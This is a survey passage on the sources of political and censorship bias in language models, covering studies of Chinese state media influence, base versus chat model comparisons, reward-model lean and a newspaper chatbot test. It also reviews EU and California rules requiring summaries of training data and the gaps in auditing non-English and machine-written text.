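The sixth study by Waight and colleagues extends the test beyond China. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their official language, so local media probably supply much of the text about local politics. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the country's official language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. For countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so.

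One possible explanation for the correlation across 37 countries is that English-language journalists write harshly about authoritarian governments, which would produce the same gap without any influence from local state media. The researchers tested this by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese, and the pattern held in all cases but one. They also asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages and did not find the same trend, so the languages of less free countries do not make models' answers more favorable to governments in general. Other differences between countries could also explain the correlation, such as how patriotic people are when they write online.

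Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive, but argue that state media control best explains all six results together. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown because nobody can compare GPT-4o with a version trained without state media. Their measure of state-coordinated media also misses most indirect influence, such as what journalists decide not to write. Most of the tests used models from 2023 and 2024, but the team reports similar results for newer models on its project website.

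### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Censorship both removes text from a corpus and adds text to it. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, including government and state media sites, and found pages from 325 of them. This shows that such pages are present but not how many there are.

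Ahmed and colleagues' main test avoids the problem of comparing two languages by comparing two Chinese scripts. A prompt can have the same words and grammar in Simplified characters, used mostly in mainland China, and Traditional characters, used mostly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects that are sensitive in China, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and used 491 random nouns as a control.

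In one example, researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Its answer in Simplified Chinese covered farming, music and festivals, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while its answer in Traditional Chinese described mass detention and genocide.

The overall results are less clear. The team measured refusals, how opinionated the answers were, how much they resembled censored text, and which adjectives the models associated with each subject. By the paper's criteria, 17 of the 28 combinations of model and measure show censorship bias when the prompt is in Chinese. But six of those 17 differences also appear for the random nouns, which there is no reason to censor. Five of the remaining 11 are differences in refusals, which the paper counts as bias in either direction, and in three of those five the model refused more often in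 Traditional Chinese.

For Anthropic's Claude models, the measure of resemblance to censored text flagged almost no answers in Simplified Chinese but many in Traditional Chinese, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The classifier behind the measure was trained to distinguish Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia, from Chinese Wikipedia, so it may partly detect style. Ahmed and colleagues say that cultural differences and unequal amounts of text in the two scripts could explain some of their findings. The study is good evidence that the script of a prompt can change the answer, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

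### Seven base models and their chat versions

Bladon and Bent tested the role of post-training more directly. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each from a different company and with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models read short accounts of invented disputes between two real countries. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The model had to say which country, A or B, acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably.

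The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter, and averaged over both orders of the countries. They report the result in log-odds:

log-odds = ln [ P(China) / P(other country) ]

A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to side with either country. Each extra point multiplies the odds in China's favour by about 2.7, so a score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1. A negative score favours the other country. The table gives the results for the four Chinese companies with English prompts and converts each score into the chance of siding with China.

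| Model | Company | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) |

Qwen went from nearly neutral to strongly preferring China, and its odds of favouring China rose by a factor of about 21. No other Chinese chat model clearly favours China, and Yi moved slightly the other way. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, became less favourable to China by 0.72 to 2.04 points.

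Bladon and Bent conclude that six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. With only seven models, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. For the Western models, moving in that direction also means only moving away from China. Mistral's chat model did not favour France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only mildly in French (+0.45).

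The Qwen result also depends on how the model has to answer. When the researchers let the chat models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. Telling Qwen to be neutral roughly halved its preference on the question of who acted more justifiably. A user who asks for an explanation might therefore see much less bias than the researchers found when the model answered without reasoning.

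### What a base model's neutral score means

The conclusion that bias starts in post-training depends on the base models being neutral, but base models do not reliably answer questions. If a base model picks a letter for an unrelated reason, such as a tendency to pick A, its score will average out to zero once the researchers swap the order of the countries. It would look neutral even if pretraining had given it a strong bias for or against China.

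Bladon and Bent checked whether the models were giving an answer. Six of the seven base models put 99 percent or more of their probability on A or B. Mistral's put only 0.04 percent there, so its score is almost meaningless. For the other six, the check shows that they followed the test's format, but not that their answers were based on the substance of the dispute.

The researchers argue that the test must work for Qwen because it detects a clear preference in the chat version, but this shows only that it works after post-training. They concede that they can't tell whether post-training creates a bias or makes an existing one visible to their test. The base version of GLM 4 scored −1.47, which is far from neutral. They suspect that Zhipu had already trained it on some instructions, and leave it out of their claim about base models.

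Another of their experiments suggests that both pretraining and post-training matter. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen's chat model most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. Alibaba's post-training data probably included neither name. The model probably learned during pretraining which names sound Chinese or English, and post-training may then have led it to favour the Chinese-sounding ones.

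### Whether the two papers conflict

Most of the findings are compatible. Waight and colleagues ask whether a model describes China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Bladon and Bent prompt models only in English, and mainly ask whether a chat model sides with China more than its base version does. A Western company's post-training could make a model more critical of China in every language, and state media in the training data could still make its Chinese answers more favourable than its English ones. Bladon and Bent also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, which are among the subjects where Chinese state influence is likely to be strongest.

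Their own figures hint at an effect from pretraining. All seven base models, which had no post-training, favoured China more with Chinese prompts than with English ones, by 0.32 points on average. If both directions were equally likely, all seven would lean the same way less than 2 percent of the time. The evidence is weak, because Mistral's base model hardly answered, and all seven read the same machine translations, whose wording might have flattered China. But the pattern is what one would expect if Chinese web text leans towards China.

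Chinese prompts also made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but overall the shift was not significantly larger than in the base models. Post-training therefore did not clearly strengthen the effect of prompting in Chinese.

The researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training matters more, and neither study shows which does. In their main experiment, Waight and colleagues gave every version of Llama 2 the same post-training. In an additional test, they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, but they did not test how much another company's methods would change the result. Bladon and Bent did not vary the pretraining text. Their title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is misleading because post-training uses data too. They also can't say whether example answers, human ratings or safety training caused the shifts.

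### Reward models that prefer left-leaning statements

Researchers can directly test one part of post-training, the reward model. This program scores possible answers, usually after learning from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives one side's arguments higher scores, the chatbot may learn to favor them too.

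Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. For each pair, GPT-3.5 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. This fits the finding by Ceron and colleagues that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by a wider margin in post-training data than in pretraining data.

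Human raters' opinions are an obvious possible source of political slant, so Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models without them. The models were trained to prefer true statements to false ones, using four collections of facts about science, well-known people and everyday life, with the few examples that mentioned politics removed. They still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

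The researchers considered whether the false statements shared some feature of style with the right-leaning ones, such as more uses of "not". A very simple model based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean for one of the four datasets but not for the others. *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, raises another possibility, which is that the models may already connect truth with certain political views and training on facts may strengthen the connection. If so, the lean began in pretraining, and post-training made it more apparent. All of these models started as Pythia models, which were pretrained on The Pile, a corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

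The statements themselves could also have caused the lean. Some political statements contain factual claims, and a model that rewards truth should prefer a statement that accepts climate science to one that doubts it. GPT-3.5 may also have written better arguments for the left. The lean varied by topic and was strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. A general preference for the left would not produce that reversal. The study tested only reward models, so it does not show how much of the lean would reach a finished chatbot.

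### The *Washington Post*'s test of chatbots

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested finished chatbots for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). It asked the models behind several chatbots more than two dozen political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

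OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments almost as often. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the newspaper's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides in 57 percent. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

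OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The word limit is a serious weakness, because 30 words leave little room for a second point of view. When a critic repeated the test without the limit, the share of GPT-5.5 answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from about 80 to 62 percent. It fell to 34 percent without any of the newspaper's instructions on length and style. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38 to 9 percent.

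Some of the questions also have a doubtful "right-leaning" answer. One asks whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, a policy many conservatives would oppose. When the critic dropped questions on which few Republicans or few Democrats take the position assigned to their side, GPT-5.5's share fell to 16 percent and Claude's to zero.

These changes do not eliminate the slant. A model can mention both sides and still favour one. When other language models scored the answers more strictly, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's remaining answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. The *Post*'s percentages are therefore a poor guide to what users see, but its ranking is more useful, because every model answered the same questions under the same 30-word limit and Gemini still included both sides.

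### What differences between companies imply

Most chatbot companies probably use much of the same web text. If so, the corpus alone can't easily explain why Gemini presents both sides and OpenAI's model usually doesn't. The difference more likely comes from choices each company makes later, in post-training or in the standing instructions that go with every prompt. The newspaper sent its own instructions directly to the models, so post-training is the more likely cause of the two.

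In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than whether the model was Chinese. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 percent of their prompts, in English as well as Chinese. That gap is much more consistent than the gap between languages within a single Western model.

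Companies may still select different pages from the same web. A Chinese developer probably uses more Chinese text, and developers in China or elsewhere may filter out political material. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that Chinese regulation causes the refusals. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found differences even among American models, mainly over progressive values. The differences among American models are harder to attribute to language or national law, but they could come from the choice of data.

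A lean shared by nearly all the models is harder to trace than a difference between them. It could come from the web text they have in common, from similar post-training, or from companies training their models on one another's output, which The Decoder suggests as an explanation for Grok. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as its corpus on most policies, which favours web text as the source. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models leaned further right and moved left after post-training, which favours post-training.

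Developers who try to build a conservative chatbot don't always succeed. The social network Gab says that it built its model, Arya, on "conservative principles", yet in the *Post*'s test Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Grok's developers seem to have had more effect. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok clearly changed as politics in Washington shifted.

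## Data that no study has measured

Most of the corpora that researchers have audited are public, mainly in English and largely written by people. The most widely used chatbots are trained on secret collections in many languages, including some text generated by other language models. Secrecy explains only part of the gap, since hardly anyone has audited the large public collections in languages other than English.

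### What developers disclose about closed corpora

Developers usually describe a new model in a model card or system card, which contains little about training data. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the 2025 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 described it only very briefly. In July 2026, Maynard, who compiles a dataset of such disclosures, found that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still described their training content in a paragraph of prose, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, its flagship model at the time.

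*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall in the average may come from changes in the test, because the 2025 edition had new indicators and covered more secretive companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. But six companies from the previous edition also scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral).

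Twenty of the indicators concern data, including its largest sources, its mix of languages and subjects, and the pay of people who write training examples. None requires a toxicity rate, a group's share or a political ratio, so a company could score 100 without publishing any figure on bias. Two would at least make an audit possible. They cover whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether the published description is detailed enough to replicate it.

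Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. This makes it hard to interpret high scores on public stereotype tests such as BBQ.

Developers used to reveal more about their training data. Google published pronoun counts for the data behind PaLM in 2022, Meta published pronoun counts and a toxicity rate for Llama 2 in 2023, and Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2's training data in 2020. All those models are obsolete. Outsiders can test whether current models complete memorised phrases, which shows that some wording was in the data but not how much of it.

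### The EU's public summary of training content

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. The form for it is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers both pretraining and post-training, and asks for:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion)
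- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that supply more than 3 percent of the public data of their kind
- the websites that the developer's own crawlers took most from, up to the top 10 percent of all the sites they scraped (small companies can list fewer)
- the names of any commercially available AI models that generated training text
- regional or demographic characteristics of the data, if this information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to describe.

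One of the Commission's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. The form is poorly suited to this because, to protect trade secrets, it doesn't require developers to report how much of the data came from each source. Its middle size band is also so wide that it would cover both a corpus of 2 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion.

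The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish them for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most large developers did not publish summaries of their training data right away. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five summaries in March and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it thought should have one but did not. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL grades each summary from A+ to F. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness,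 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. Smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the best grades.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form asks for websites, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety" without identifying the filters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions maths sites, software, reference works and web addresses ending in .com, .org and .net. The summary has no entry for demographic characteristics.

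These answers are typical. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without saying which version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every few weeks or months, so the name alone doesn't identify which pages a provider used.

On the form itself, the Commission asks for the websites' names and gives "example.com" as a model answer, so the developers' reading is hard to defend. They have some excuse, because the explanatory notice describes the list of websites as a summary in "narrative form", which could mean a description in prose. The AI Office may soon have to decide the matter. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers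 on 24 August 2026.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training data that covers 12 topics (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). These include the datasets' owners or sources, the number of data points, whether the data include personal or copyrighted material, how and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. None of the 12 topics concerns toxicity, demographic groups or politics. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably use its general law against unfair competition to enforce it.

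The first filings were vague, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It names no dataset and gives the size only as "trillions of tokens". It says OpenAI started collecting data in about 2018, but the company's EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may refer to the age of the pages, but neither document explains the difference.

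xAI published a similarly broad summary and sued to block the law. In its complaint, the company calls training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product and help people judge where a system's biases might come from.

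On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The main constitutional questions will still be open whichever way the court rules.

### Why the summaries do not allow an audit

Neither law would let an outsider calculate a toxicity rate, a group's share or a political ratio. Researchers need the text itself for that, or at least the amount from each source and the filters the developer used.

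Suppose a developer discloses that it trained on news sites, where 1 percent of pages are toxic, and forums, where 5 percent are. The corpus is 1.4 percent toxic if nine tenths of the pages come from news sites, and 3 percent toxic if half do. Without the proportions, a reader knows only that the figure lies between 1 and 5 percent. Filters add more uncertainty. C4's blocklist removed documents labelled African American English at several times the average rate, so a researcher who knew the crawl but not the blocklist would badly overestimate the dialect's share.

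A full list of websites would still be useful, especially for studying political leaning. Researchers could check whether it contained *The Guardian*, *National Review* and other outlets with a known leaning. But they could not see how many articles came from each. The list would also omit any site whose pages reached the developer only through Common Crawl, because the form treats Common Crawl as a separate public dataset.

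Both companies also train on some of their users' conversations, depending on the users' settings. Who appears in that text, and whose English it contains, depends on who uses each chatbot and lets the company keep the data, so researchers could not use a public crawl as a substitute.

### Languages other than English

Few measurements of non-English corpora have been published. *ChineseWebText 2.0* scored a large Chinese corpus for toxicity, and Waight and colleagues measured how much of the Chinese text in CulturaX repeats state media. But no one appears to have published the shares of different social groups, or the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning content, for a large pretraining corpus in a language other than English. Outsiders could audit many such corpora now, because the multilingual corpora CulturaX (which covers 167 languages), FineWeb-2 and HPLT v3 are free to download.

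Van Oort and colleagues, who built the Dutch GPT-NL corpus, looked for harmful material in it but did not publish a rate. They read samples from each collection, ran a filter for harmful language and gave the collection a risk level. When training their own model, they planned to repeat the riskier collections less often. They kept some archives with "a lot of harmful content", all of it in works at least a hundred years old, for their historical value. Other developers can use the published risk levels to see where to be careful, but nobody can compare these levels with a toxicity rate for an English corpus.

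The team also warns that a Dutch language filter might score dialects lower than standard Dutch, and so remove them more often. They adjusted the filter thresholds for each collection after reading borderline examples. This is a sensible precaution against a problem that English corpora share, although the paper doesn't report whether the adjustments saved any text in dialect.

Researchers can't reuse the English methods unchanged for other languages. Perspective API makes different errors in German and Hindi than in English, so if an audit used it to compare toxicity across the languages in a corpus, the results would partly reflect the classifier's accuracy in each language.

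Counting pronouns to measure gender fails in Finnish and Turkish, which each have a single word for "he" and "she", and in Spanish, whose speakers usually leave the pronoun out. Meta's counts use a list of identity terms in American English, with categories that reflect American society. An audit for India would need a category for caste, for instance.

The left-right labels have the same problem. Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on articles from American news sites, but they tested the language models on 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. An article from Denmark or the Netherlands on that proposal could enter the comparison only if it was in English and the classifier first labelled it left or right in American terms.

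In some languages, the documents don't suit a single political label. Papers from municipal councils supply 14.1 billion of GPT-NL's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, or 39 percent. The minutes of one meeting may contain speeches from every party on the council, so calling the whole document left, right or neutral would be meaningless. An audit could do better by counting each party's words, at least where the minutes identify the speakers, and it would not need a classifier or American definitions of left and right.

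### Machine-written text

Models also learn from text that other models wrote, and developers include some of it deliberately. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with internal and third-party models, to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also reports using synthetic data but doesn't name the models that generated it. Neither company says what share of its training data is synthetic, and the EU form has no question about it.

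Machine translations of YouTube transcripts and sentences generated from the database Wikidata make up 7.5 billion of GPT-NL's Dutch tokens, or 21 percent. Both could skew the data, but Van Oort and colleagues measured neither effect. The Spanish "es médico" ("is a doctor"), for example, has no pronoun, so a program translating it into Dutch has to choose between "he" and "she". If it usually chose "he", it would add references to men that were not in the original. For the Wikidata text, the team kept only people who have a Wikipedia page, so the text repeats any imbalance in whom Wikipedia covers.

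Other machine-written text gets into a corpus by accident, as part of the web. This began before modern chatbots. Many of the patents in C4, which dates from 2019, are probably machine translations, and Deas and colleagues' judges thought that much of the apparent African American English in C4 was not written by a human. Neither finding measures the machine-written share of a whole corpus, and newer crawls presumably contain much more machine-written text. The EU summaries won't show this share either, because chatbot-written pages collected by Common Crawl count as public data rather than synthetic data.

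Software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes, but researchers could estimate how often it wrongly flags human writing by running it on pages from before 2019, nearly all of which predate chatbots. They could then use that estimate to correct its results on newer pages, as with toxicity rates.

The share of machine-written text matters because such text may lean differently from human writing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every thousand human-written documents lean left and 20 lean right, while 40 of every thousand machine-written documents lean left and 8 lean right. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 2 in a corpus with no machine-written text, 2.3 if a fifth of the documents are machine-written, and 2.9 if half are. The effect could be largest in smaller languages, since OpenAI generates text partly for languages where training data is scarce.

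No study seems to have compared the human-written and machine-written parts of a large corpus for toxicity, demographic representation or political leaning. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* suggests that sentences rewritten by Llama may carry Llama's biases, but there is little other evidence on how the two kinds of text differ.

Post-training datasets often contain machine-written answers. So far researchers have measured only the political leaning of these datasets, and only for a few open ones. Ceron and colleagues sampled 200,000 of Olmo 3's example dialogues but kept only the 144,927 that a classifier recognised as English, so the leaning of the other 28 percent is unknown.

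A toxicity rate for post-training data would also need a new definition. A dialogue that teaches a model to refuse may open with a hateful request, and preference data may include an abusive answer so that the model learns to avoid it. A useful audit would score the user's words, the preferred answers and the rejected answers separately. For closed models, only the companies that develop them can do this.

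### Coverage by type of data

In the table, "measured" means published figures exist for several corpora, and "partly measured" means the figures cover only a few corpora or one aspect of the subject. "Unmeasured" means there are no known figures.

| | Open English corpora | Other languages | Post-training data | Closed corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic representation | Partly measured: many counts of people mentioned, but only indirect clues to authors | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured: PaLM (2022) and Llama 2 (2023) only |
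| Toxicity | Measured, but the rates depend on the tool | Partly measured: one Chinese corpus | Unmeasured | Partly measured: GPT-2's WebText (2019) and Llama 2 (2023) only |
| Political leaning | Measured, by American definitions | Partly measured: state-media wording in Chinese web text | Partly measured: English text in the open Olmo sets | Unmeasured |
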